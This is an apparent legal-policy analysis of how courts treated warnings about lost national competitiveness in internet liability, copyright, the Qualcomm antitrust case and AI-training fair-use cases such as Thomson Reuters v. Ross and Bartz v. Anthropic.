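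At the argument in February 2023, the justices took the economic warnings seriously. Chief Justice John Roberts noted the amici's claim that the internet would be "sunk" if the Court waited for Congress to fix a bad ruling. Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that a broad decision could "crash the digital economy", as Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) reported. The government's lawyer, Malcolm Stewart, replied that most of the forecasts misread his position. He argued that platforms should be liable for their own choices in recommending material, but not for the material itself, and that those choices would seldom break any law.

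Kavanaugh said the government was asking the Court for a precise prediction that the consequences would be mild, and added, "I don't know how we can assess that in any meaningful way". He suggested leaving the law as it was so that Congress could consider the effects. In *Chakrabarty*, Burger had set forecasts aside because the Court could not judge them. Kavanaugh's approach gives them more influence, because uncertainty about a forecast becomes a reason to keep the existing rule. A party that already benefits from the rule can then win without showing that its prediction is right.

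The Court ultimately avoided interpreting section 230. On 18 May 2023 it held unanimously, in a companion case against Twitter, that running an ordinary platform that terrorists also use does not amount to aiding an attack. The Gonzalez family's claims were nearly the same, so the Court sent their case back in a three-page unsigned opinion that did not mention the economic warnings. The family would probably have lost even if nobody had filed a brief about the digital economy. The briefs may have made the justices glad to avoid section 230, but courts ordinarily avoid questions they need not answer, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised the possibility of resolving the case this way at the argument.

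### *Cox v. Sony*

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so the music industry could sue Cox Communications, which sells internet access to millions of homes. In 2013 and 2014 a monitoring firm sent Cox more than 163,000 notices linking its customers to illegal music sharing. Cox disconnected 32 customers for infringement in that period and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. Cox could not use copyright law's safe harbour, because a court had held in an earlier suit that it did not enforce its policy on repeat infringers. A jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). That is about $6,000 per notice, far more than Cox could have earned by keeping the customers. An appeals court threw out the damages but left Cox liable for contributing to the infringement.

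Before the Supreme Court, Cox and the federal government argued mainly that people would lose their internet connections. If a provider is liable once it has been warned of a customer's copyright infringement, it must consider cutting off a household because of one teenager, or a hospital or university because of one user. This argument does not depend on national leadership in technology. It is the objection to notice-based liability from *Zeran*, and it is stronger here because a provider can't delete a single song and can only disconnect the whole building.

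The Court ruled for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a provider contributes to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service designed for it. Knowing that some customers infringe is no longer enough. Thomas relied on the Court's earlier copyright cases, not on forecasts about the industry. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept a broader test (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026). Under the majority's rule, access providers have much less reason to meet the conditions of the 1998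 safe harbour, since they now have little liability to escape.

*SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, places *Cox* in a line of cases that began about forty years earlier with Sony's video recorders. That earlier dispute did include a competitiveness argument, which favoured restriction. Hollywood studios sued Sony because people used its machines to copy broadcasts. Jack Valenti, the studios' chief lobbyist, told a House subcommittee in 1982 that film was the one American product that the Japanese could not displace or clone, and he asked Congress to protect it from a Japanese machine. Congress did not act, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Sony could sell a device with substantial lawful uses. Because Valenti's side lost, his warning could be tested, and within a few years the studios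 were earning more from videocassettes than from American cinemas.

### Changes to immunity in 2025 and 2026

American courts disagree over whether section 230 protects a platform's own design. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia allowed a suit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old who copied a "blackout challenge" video, because it regarded the app's recommendation of the video as TikTok's own speech. The court that had decided *Zeran* took the opposite view in February 2025, holding that Facebook's ranking of racist posts was ordinary publishing, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Other plaintiffs sue over features such as endless scrolling rather than over content, which avoids this dispute. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in one such suit.

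In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. The requirement took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. Civil liberties groups objected that platforms would delete lawful pictures rather than check them. The incentive in the example above would lead platforms to do this, but leaving up an image published without consent also does much more harm than leaving up most defamatory posts.

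Broader bills have stalled. *Section 230 Retrospective* (Cox, 2022), a former congressman's account of his own law, lists six with conflicting aims, including the EARN IT Act, directed at child abuse material, and the Stop the Censorship Act. The executive branch also proposed changes in 2020 (Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*, 2021). In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill to repeal the section after two years, hoping to force a negotiation, but Congress has not passed it.

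Foreign courts have also moved away from immunity. In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court struck down part of a 2014 law that generally made platforms liable only if they disobeyed a court order. Platforms are now liable for many kinds of content if they fail to remove it after notice. The following month the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazilian practices. It complained, among other things, that Brazil might undermine the competitiveness of American companies by retaliating against them for failing to censor political speech. The US government thus made a competitiveness argument, although the new liability also applies to Brazilian platforms.

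In December 2025 the European Court of Justice decided a case with facts much like Zeran's. On a Romanian site, someone had posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but others had already copied it. The court held that the site was responsible under data protection law and could not rely on the directive's protection for hosts. The site must identify advertisements containing such sensitive data before publishing them, and removing them after notice is no longer sufficient.

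### Whether law made Silicon Valley

*How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), by the law professor Anupam Chander, makes the best-known case for the premise. It compares American lawmakers of the 1990s with the nineteenth-century judges who, in Horwitz's account, subsidised industry by relieving it of liability. Section 230, the copyright safe harbour, flexible copyright rules such as fair use, and weak privacy law let American companies try things that were risky elsewhere. These companies grew at home and then expanded abroad. Europe and Asia worried more about copyright owners and individuals, and Chander argues that this held back their entrepreneurs. One of his examples is Isamu Kaneko, a Japanese programmer whom police arrested in 2004 for writing file-sharing software. A court convicted him, and he cleared his name only years later.

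Chander's argument is strongest for services made almost entirely of other people's material, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, which investors would probably not have financed under the Prodigy ruling. The argument is weaker for Amazon's early retail business. The EU directive of 2000 also narrowed the gap between American and European law on hosting, so the argument depends largely on differences in privacy and copyright law. Chander's reliance on Horwitz does not help him much, since Schwartz's reading of the accident cases undermined the idea of a general subsidy. But Chander doesn't have to infer a motive from judges' opinions, because Congress stated openly in 1996 that it wanted to free the internet from regulation.

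American internet companies had other advantages that would have helped them under almost any liability rule. American pension funds had been putting money into venture capital since the Labor Department relaxed its investment rules in 1979, and by 2000 American venture funds were investing several times as much as European ones. A new American site could reach about 280 million people in one language, while the European Union had fifteen countries and eleven official languages. Engineers had gathered around Stanford University, defence contractors and chip makers decades before the web existed. Section 230 applied throughout the United States, so it cannot explain why the industry grew in northern California rather than in another state, though it might explain part of the difference between the United States and France.

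China is the hardest case for Chander's argument. Its government holds platforms responsible for what users post, and the companies employ large numbers of censors. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance still became giants, but they had a huge market and the state blocked most of their American competitors. With those advantages, they evidently did not need immunity. ByteDance's success abroad with TikTok fits the view that the liability rule depends on where a company operates, since TikTok could claim the same immunity as YouTube in the United States.

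Two lawsuits against eBay allow a better-controlled comparison. In 2008 courts in Paris and New York ruled on luxury brands' claims that the American auction site let users sell counterfeits. The Paris court ordered eBay to pay the LVMH group nearly €40 million, which an appeals court later cut to under €6 million. Two weeks after the Paris ruling, in July, the New York court ruled for eBay against Tiffany because the site removed the listings it knew about. The stricter French law cost eBay money, but eBay stayed in France and no French company replaced it. A young French company might not have survived the same judgment, however, which is closer to what Chander has in mind.

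The United States has meanwhile tried to export section 230's protection. Its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, in force since 2020, requires all three countries to give intermediaries similar protection. This makes sense if American platforms already dominate their neighbours' markets and want fewer lawsuits there, but it would be self-defeating if America's lead depended on foreign companies bearing heavier legal burdens.

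The one clear case of companies moving abroad involves sites for sex advertisements. In 2018 Congress removed websites' immunity for promoting prostitution and sex trafficking, and federal agents seized Backpage, the largest such site. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2021 that these sites had since moved overseas, which made investigations harder. Prosecutors regretted the loss of evidence, but no one in Congress complained that the country had lost the industry.

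### Investment after the Cablevision ruling

Josh Lerner, an economist at Harvard Business School, tried to measure the value of a favourable ruling. Cablevision, a New York cable company, had planned to let customers record television programmes on hard drives at its premises instead of on a box at home. Film and television companies sued. In August 2008 a federal appeals court held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the recordings, and that playing a recording back to the customer who made it was not a public performance. Other companies that stored customers' files online could hope for the same treatment.

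In a 2011 study, *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*, Lerner compared American and European investment before and after the ruling. Because the ruling did not apply in Europe, he used European investment to estimate what would have happened in America without it, and he also accounted for general trends in technology investment. He estimated that the ruling had added between $728 million and $1.3 billion to American cloud investment over two and a half years. Earlier research had found that venture capital produced about three times as many patents per dollar as corporate research spending, so Lerner calculated that the added investment was equivalent to $2 billion to $5 billion of ordinary research spending.

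The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members benefited from the ruling, paid for the study. That is a reason to examine the design closely, and it has weak points. The comparison assumes that American and European cloud investment would otherwise have moved together, but Amazon had started selling cloud storage in 2006 and the American industry was already ahead. Lehman Brothers collapsed six weeks after the ruling, and the financial crisis may not have affected American and European investors equally. Many cloud companies sold accounting or sales software, so a decision about recorded television hardly mattered to them. The Supreme Court could also have reversed the ruling until it declined to hear the case in June 2009.

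Lerner later extended the work with Greg Rafert in *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), which reported lower cloud investment in France and Germany after courts there ruled against similar recording services. Finding the opposite effect after the opposite decision makes coincidence less likely, though there were so few European deals that a handful of large ones could change the figures. Both studies measure the gap in investment between places, which would widen whether investors moved money from Paris to Boston or new money appeared in Boston. Only the move would confirm a competitiveness argument, while new money would support the growth argument.

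Aereo rented customers tiny individual antennas and recorded broadcasts for them online, a system its engineers had designed to fit the Cablevision ruling. When the case reached the Supreme Court, technology groups warned that a decision against Aereo would endanger investment in cloud computing. The Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three in 2014, and the company filed for bankruptcy that November. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $7.9 billion in 2015. The warning was wrong about the decision the Court actually made, but Justice Stephen Breyer had deliberately limited that decision to services resembling cable television and left the question of remote storage undecided.

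## The Qualcomm antitrust case and 5G

In the internet cases, most warnings about lost investment came from companies and trade groups. After the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) won an antitrust case against the chipmaker Qualcomm in 2019, officials of the Defense and Energy Departments declared under penalty of perjury that weakening Qualcomm could let China dominate 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. The Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law alongside the FTC, also sided with Qualcomm.

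### Qualcomm's licences

Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and licenses patents on much of the technology the networks use. All phones on a network must follow the same technical standard, so the owner of a patent that the standard requires could refuse to license it or charge the whole industry excessive royalties. Standard-setting bodies therefore adopt a patented technology only if the owner promises to license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

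Qualcomm charged phone makers a share of the price of each phone. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019) put the usual royalty at 5 per cent for patents on CDMA, an older network technology. Qualcomm did not count any part of the price above $400, so this royalty was at most $20 per phone. Phone makers owed it even on phones that contained another company's chip. Qualcomm refused to sell chips to anyone who had not signed a licence, a policy the industry called "no license, no chips". It also refused to license competing chipmakers, although in 1999 it had been collecting 3 per cent of chip sales from some of them. In 2016 its licensing division earned $7.7 billion, more than the combined licensing revenue of twelve other patent owners, including Ericsson and Nokia.

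The FTC sued Qualcomm in January 2017, arguing that phone makers could not do without its chips and so accepted royalties they would otherwise have fought in court. Suppose a fair royalty is $6 and the threat to withhold chips raises it to $10. A phone maker that can spend $30 on the chip and royalty together then has $20 left for a competitor's chip instead of $24. Qualcomm must also sell its chip for $20, but it collects the extra $4 as a royalty. The competitor loses $4 per phone that it could have spent on designing its next chip.

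### Koh's injunction

Judge Lucy Koh heard the case without a jury in January 2019 and ruled for the FTC on 21 May. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, her order barred Qualcomm from making the supply of chips depend on a licence and required it to renegotiate licences in good faith, without threatening a customer's supply. Qualcomm also had to license competing chipmakers and report to the FTC for seven years. The order also barred exclusive supply deals and protected customers who spoke to government agencies.

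The injunction applied worldwide. It covered 5G chips, although the trial had concerned older ones, because Koh thought Qualcomm was likely to repeat its conduct in the new market. On 3 July she refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal (Bloomberg News, *Qualcomm loses bid to pause FTC antitrust ruling*, 2019). Qualcomm then asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to suspend the parts on licensing.

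### What the three departments said

The U.S. Department of Justice devoted most of its *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019), filed on 16 July, to arguing that Koh had misapplied antitrust law. In the rest, it predicted that lower royalties would leave Qualcomm less money for research, which would shrink its influence over 5G standards and allow Chinese companies to take its place.

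Ellen Lord, an under secretary of defense, called leadership in 5G standards a "zero-sum game" and wrote that decisions made then would have effects for decades. China had played little part in setting the 3G and 4G standards, but Huawei and other Chinese companies were now heavily involved in 5G. She feared espionage because Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work. Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, added that no other American company could replace Qualcomm, whose chips the department used to help secure its own facilities.

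This was a competitiveness argument presented as one about national security. It had one advantage over the arguments in the patent and internet cases. The rules in those cases bound foreign and American firms alike, but Koh's injunction bound only Qualcomm, so its foreign competitors would have escaped the burden.

The declarations gave weaker support for the link between the injunction and the harm. Lord wrote that any measure that "inappropriately" limited Qualcomm's ability to invest could harm national security, and Everett warned about remedies that caused "undue financial strain". The court had to decide whether the injunction was inappropriate or undue. Neither official discussed the injunction's terms or estimated how much money Qualcomm would lose.

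In its reply, the Federal Trade Commission (2019) pointed out that Qualcomm could still charge market prices for its chips and the fair value of its patents. From 2015 to 2017, the company had spent $16.2 billion on research and $25.6 billion on dividends and share buybacks. It could therefore have absorbed lower royalties without cutting research, though its managers might not have chosen to. The FTC also quoted a speech from two months earlier in which Roger Alford, a Justice Department antitrust official, criticised governments that use antitrust law for "supporting national champions". The FTC argued that if security required a subsidy for Qualcomm, Congress should provide it.

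Intel, the main American alternative to Qualcomm, announced in April 2019 that it was giving up 5G phone modems. Koh had found that Qualcomm's practices drove competitors out of the market, so on her findings the country depended on one supplier partly because of the conduct she was trying to stop. This would have been a better reply to the argument that Qualcomm had no substitute.

### The stay

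A court deciding whether to grant a stay considers the applicant's chance of winning the appeal, the irreparable harm the applicant would suffer without one, the harm to others and the public interest. On 23 August 2019, three Ninth Circuit judges granted Qualcomm's request for a stay in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated*.

In assessing Qualcomm's chance of winning, the judges found "serious questions" about whether antitrust law obliged it to license its competitors. Companies can usually choose whom they deal with, and the judges noted the Justice Department's "stark disagreement" with the FTC on this question. They found irreparable harm on commercial grounds, because Qualcomm would have to renegotiate many contracts and could not easily reverse the changes if it won. They did not mention research or security in that finding.

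The judges discussed national security only when they weighed the public interest. They wrote that the Defense and Energy Departments "aver that the injunction threatens national security", and that the Justice Department thought the injunction harmed consumers. The order does not mention 5G or China. It also makes the declarations sound more certain than they were, since Lord and Everett had warned only about what certain kinds of measures could do.

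The filings probably mattered more because they showed that the government disagreed with itself. When a federal agency opposes a stay, courts normally treat its interest and the public interest as the same, which would have favoured the FTC. The judges declined to do so here, calling the case "unique" because "the government itself is divided". According to The Register (2019), this disagreement apparently decided the matter. The Justice Department also took some credit, telling the Ninth Circuit in the United States' *Motion to Participate in Oral Argument* (2020) that the July filing had "assisted" the judges with the stay.

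Qualcomm would probably have obtained the stay anyway. It needed to show only a fair prospect of winning its appeal, not that it was likely to win. The FTC's lawyers had also chosen to argue that the royalties harmed competition rather than rest their case on a general duty to license competitors. Qualcomm's *Reply in Support of Motion for Partial Stay of Injunction Pending Appeal* (2019) treated the choice as a concession that "easily justifies a stay".

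The first three of the four questions set out at the start have simple answers here. Three departments and Qualcomm made the argument, the judges mentioned part of it, and the outcome matched it. The fourth question, the comparison, is harder. Koh had refused a stay before Lord and Everett signed their declarations, but she was reviewing her own ruling, which she had less reason to doubt than an appeals court would. The warnings about China were probably unnecessary to the outcome. The Justice Department's view of antitrust law, which was not a competitiveness argument, is more likely to have influenced the judges.

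### The reversal

In the main appeal, the Justice Department repeated its national security claim, and one of its lawyers argued alongside Qualcomm's in February 2020. A different three-judge panel ruled unanimously for Qualcomm on 11 August.

The summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc* (2020) gives only antitrust reasons. The judges held that Qualcomm had no duty to license competing chipmakers. The Supreme Court had found such a duty in 1985, when a ski resort ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller neighbour and gave up short-term income to hurt it. Qualcomm gave up no such income, because it made more money by licensing phone makers. Any breach of its promise to the standard-setting bodies was a matter for contract or tort law.

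They also rejected the theory that the royalties were a surcharge on competitors' chips, calling Qualcomm's policy "chip-supplier neutral". In the example above, the phone maker owes $10 whichever chip it buys, so the royalty gives it no reason to prefer Qualcomm's. Qualcomm also receives the same $10 when a competitor makes the sale, so the royalty does not help it undercut anyone, though the FTC argued that a competitor with $4 less per phone becomes weaker over time. Phone buyers might be paying too much, but the judges were looking for harm to competition among chipmakers. Qualcomm's deals with Apple had not shut out enough competition to be illegal, and Apple had already ended them.

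Doubts about the FTC's theory long predated the warnings about 5G. Maureen Ohlhausen, one of the three commissioners in office when the FTC sued, published a dissent. After the trial another commissioner, Christine Wilson, criticised both the duty to license competitors and the breadth of the injunction, as Winston & Strawn's *The Antitrust Implications of Judge Koh's Recent Decision in FTC v. Qualcomm* describes. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *District Court Decision in FTC v. Qualcomm Spawns Controversy* (2019) found that Koh's 233-page decision contained many facts but little legal and economic analysis. The evidence included an internal document in which Qualcomm staff listed destroying a competitor's profit margin among the reasons to refuse it a licence. The appeals judges thought such evidence showed hard competition, which is legal.

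The national security argument therefore almost certainly did not change the final judgment. The two rulings allow an unusually close comparison because the same parties made the same argument to the same court within a year. The panel that weighed harms mentioned national security in one clause, and the later ruling on what the Sherman Act prohibits did not rely on it. This is only modest support for the idea that such arguments carry more weight when judges balance harms than when they interpret law, because the first panel also had stronger reasons for its decision. In *Northern Securities* (1904), the justices likewise gave no weight to Hill's plans for trade with Asia.

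The Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case in October 2020, and in March 2021 the FTC decided not to take it to the Supreme Court.

### 5G after the case

Because Qualcomm won, nobody can check directly whether the injunction would have made the United States lose its position in 5G. The company prospered, raising its research spending from $5.4 billion in 2019 to about $9 billion in 2024 and remaining a leading supplier of 5G phone chips.

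Protecting Qualcomm's royalties evidently did not keep China from gaining the influence over 5G that Lord feared, though China might have gained more if Qualcomm had lost. By most counts, Huawei has declared more patents essential to 5G than any other company. By the end of 2024, China had more than four million 5G base stations, far more than any other country. The largest makers of network equipment are Chinese and European. American export controls probably affected the competition more than any royalty could. They cut Huawei off from the most advanced chip factories in 2020, and Huawei did not sell 5G phones with its own new chips again until 2023.

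Other countries did order Qualcomm to change its licensing. In 2015 Chinese regulators fined it about $975 million and made it charge royalties on only 65 per cent of the price of phones made and sold in China, so a 5 per cent royalty on a $300 phone came to $9.75 instead of $15. Qualcomm's research spending stayed between $5.1 billion and $5.7 billion a year from 2015 to 2019, and in 2018 American officials reviewing a hostile takeover bid for the company still called it the leader in 5G. In December 2016 South Korea's competition authority went further than China's regulators, with orders much like Koh's on renegotiating licences and dealing with competing chipmakers. Korean courts refused to suspend the orders, and the Supreme Court there upheld them in 2023.

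Both countries' orders were narrower than Koh's worldwide injunction, so they do not show that the injunction would have been harmless, but they count against Lord's broader claim that any substantial loss of revenue, even a brief one, endangered the company's lead.

### Antitrust and national champions

The government's filings rested on the belief that suing a country's strongest firm helps its foreign competitors. The economist Richard Langlois, in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust*, describes American policy as one of "undermining its national champions" and disputes common defences of it. One is that a 1956 antitrust settlement spread the transistor by forcing AT&T to license its patents. AT&T was already licensing them. In 1952, 35 firms paid $25,000 each to attend a symposium where its engineers explained the device. Another is that fear of antitrust suits stopped IBM from dominating personal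 computers. Langlois replies that IBM failed to see how large the market would become, and left the operating system to Microsoft because it saw no disadvantage in doing so.

Langlois mainly criticizes Wu, whose comparison of four industries appeared earlier. Wu thinks that domestic competition trains firms, and that a country does better to have its own firms provide that competition than to wait for imports. In his view, weak rivalry among American carmakers in the 1960s left them exposed to Japanese competitors. He also credits the 1984 break-up of AT&T with making room for online services, which became a major American export. Langlois says the break-up was mostly deregulation, and that AT&T partly wanted it because it hoped to sell computers.

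Langlois's evidence shows mainly that antitrust suits achieved less than their admirers claim, not that they handed industries to foreigners. He himself notes that American technology companies are now among the most valuable in the world.

A better example for the critics is RCA, the leading American television company. Its 1958 antitrust settlement let American firms use its colour television patents for free. RCA could still charge foreigners, so it sought income by licensing Japanese manufacturers, which later took much of the American market. The settlement was only one of several reasons for that, but the case suggests asking who would replace a national champion. IBM gave way to other American firms, such as Microsoft and Intel, whereas Qualcomm's likely replacements in 2019, with Intel leaving the modem market, were mostly Asian. This made the government's fear more reasonable for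 Qualcomm than for IBM.

The argument has since gained support inside the Justice Department. In January 2025 the department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks, a competing maker of wireless networking equipment, for $14 billion. It settled in June, shortly before the trial, and let the purchase go ahead with conditions. According to press reports, intelligence officials had urged approval because the combined company could compete better with Huawei. In July the department dismissed two antitrust officials who had reportedly objected to how the settlement was reached. They were Alford, whose speech the FTC had quoted against Qualcomm, and William Rinner, who had signed the government's statement in Qualcomm's favour.

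## Decided American cases on AI training and copyright

Qualcomm's supporters had to fit their warning about China into the legal test for a stay. Companies that train AI on other people's writing can make competitiveness arguments more directly, because in 2021 the Supreme Court told judges to consider public benefits when deciding whether copying is lawful. In three of the leading cases on AI training, Ross Intelligence lost, Meta won, and Anthropic won on the training itself but paid $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books.

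### How training copies a work

A language model learns by guessing the next word. Its developer first downloads web pages or scans books and stores the text. Software then removes duplicates and stray page numbers, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a number. During training, the computer loads a passage and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After "the cat sat on the", an untrained model might put the chance of "mat" at one in 50,000. If "mat" does come next, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its guesses, to make "mat" slightly more likely in that position. Large models go through trillions of tokens this way.

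A copyright owner has the exclusive right to make copies, and training copies a work when the file is downloaded, when it is cleaned and when it is loaded into the computer's memory. Each copy needs permission or a legal excuse, even if no customer ever sees it. The finished model contains parameters rather than pages of text, although it can sometimes repeat a passage that appeared many times in the data.

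American copyright law generally does not cover copying done abroad. A strict ruling on training would therefore bind developers that train in the United States but not those that train in China, even if both sell to Americans. Courts have barely addressed whether a copyright owner could keep a foreign model trained on unlicensed books out of the American market. The unequal effect of a strict ruling gives AI developers a stronger competitiveness argument than biotechnology companies had in 1980, when refusing patents would have left firms of every nationality in the same position. But an American company could also move its training abroad, and the country might then lose some data centres but keep the company.

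### The four factors and *Google v. Oracle*

Fair use is the American rule that makes some unlicensed copying lawful. The Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts;
3. how much of the work the copier took;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

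The first and fourth fair use factors usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning it gives the material a new purpose or character. In a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, the Supreme Court held that a new artistic meaning is not enough when the copy is commercial and serves much the same purpose as the original.

*Google v. Oracle* (2021) also concerned the fourth factor. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java's "declaring code", which programmers use to call the language's ready-made routines, so that those who knew Java could write apps for Android phones using familiar commands. Google wrote the routines themselves. Oracle, which owned the copyright, sought billions of dollars. The Court ruled for Google by six votes to two. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that courts applying the fourth factor must consider the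 public benefits that the copying is likely to produce as well as the owner's lost income. He suggested asking whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern with new creative expression, and how important they are compared with the money lost. He thought that enforcing Oracle's copyright would have let one company limit the creativity of future programmers.

An AI developer can try to count national leadership among the public benefits, but Breyer's question about creative expression makes this difficult because staying ahead of China is not a form of expression. The growth argument that AI will help people write, study and invent fits his test more easily.

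### Westlaw's headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database that adds headnotes to court opinions. Headnotes are short summaries of points of law, written by editors and linked to the passages they summarise. Three University of Toronto students founded Ross Intelligence to build a search tool that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. The tool was not generative AI, because it wrote no text of its own.

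According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train Ross's software. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages that the contractor's staff had graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The software was trained on these graded examples until it could match passages to new questions.

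Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020, and Ross closed early the next year because the suit had left it unable to raise money. Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, at first wanted a jury to decide fair use, including whether the public gained more from "protecting a creator or a copier" (Skadden, *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025). In February 2025 he changed his mind and granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on most of the headnotes at issue. He had compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the opinions, and found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could deny the copying (Bibas, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2025).

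Bibas also decided that the remaining disagreements were about how to apply the law and did not need a jury, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not*. This matters for forecasts because a judge who treats the public interest as a legal question need not hear witnesses about it. According to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor Is Not Fair*, Bibas accepted that access to the law benefits the public but found that this was not enough to favor Ross, which could have written its own questions.

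### Ross's appeal

Ross told the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, that the ruling endangered the American lead in AI. It combined this competitiveness argument with a growth argument. Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025) reports that Ross's opening brief claimed the copying had "radically promoted scientific progress" and widened access to justice.

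ChatGPT Is Eating the World's page on *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists ten amicus briefs for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters. Ross's supporters included the Foundation for American Innovation and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2025), which filed with NetChoice and another trade group. Film studios, record companies and publishers supported Thomson Reuters. Neither list includes the federal government.

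On 12 March 2026 Ross added a national security argument in a letter to the judges. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had gone to court that week against the Defense Department. Ross argued that Anthropic's filings showed fair use in AI training to be "paramount" to national security, because the government relies heavily on models that need training data (Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026)). Ross did not explain in the letter how a ruling against it would harm the Defense Department. The department's interest was in generative models from companies such as Anthropic, and a ruling on a tool that quoted judicial opinions would not have taken those away.

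Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, dropped the subject of foreign competition when he appeared before the judges on 11 June. The Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026) shows him appealing repeatedly to "the AI revolution", but nobody mentioned China, foreign rivals or national security. He came closest near the end, when he said that start-ups must raise money and move fast, and Judge Emil Bove answered that this sounded "very commercial" for an argument about public policy. Davies replied that America owed its position in AI to the energy of such companies, which is an argument about growth rather than foreign competition.

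The judges asked mostly about Westlaw's market. Davies agreed that Ross was a direct competitor and said, "We want competition in this country." He meant competition in the antitrust sense, but the admission hurt his copyright case because it suggested that Ross's product could replace Westlaw. Bove also pointed out that Ross's employees could have read the opinions themselves. Davies answered that the law does not require copying to be necessary. He may have been right about the law, but if Ross could have built the same tool without the headnotes, future developers could still build such tools after a ruling against Ross, with some additional time and money.

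In September, while the judges were deciding, Ross pointed them to a statement on AI training that the Justice Department had filed in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

The court affirmed Bibas's ruling on 29 September. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote that Ross had framed the case as being about "the future of AI legal technology", but that it was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She noted that copyright disputes often involve new technology and that the court regularly applies established principles to it. On the first factor, she accepted that using headnotes for training was slightly different from Westlaw's own use, but called it "minimally transformative at best" because the result was a legal research service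 for the same customers (TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026)).

In her introduction, she responds to what she describes as Ross's complaint that Thomson Reuters wanted to "squelch innovative AI technology". She does not mention foreign rivals or national security there. Ross lost, so the competitiveness argument did not change who won.

Ross's warning about the national industry might still have made the ruling narrower. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed they were not deciding a generative AI case. A court worried about the industry would have reason to limit its ruling this way. But Bibas had put the same limit in his February 2025 opinion, months before Ross filed its appeal brief, so the limit is poor evidence that the warning influenced the judges.

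### Anthropic's seven million pirated books

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in California. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a permanent library and chose books from it for training.

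In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled on summary judgment on 23 June 2025 and treated each kind of copying separately. He held that training was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative." The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup compared their fear of new competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce more writers. Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with one digital copy. He held that downloading pirated books to build a library was not fair use, and doubted that any company could justify piracy by later using the books lawfully. He set the piracy claim for trial.

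In July he allowed the authors to represent the owners of all the eligible pirated books. American law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the upper end reserved for wilful infringement. For the roughly 482,000 works that the case eventually covered, the total could have been anywhere from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic asked him to pause the case during an appeal, warning that the company might face ruin. Trade associations told the Ninth Circuit that such a large class action threatened immense harm to the young AI industry and to America's technological competitiveness.

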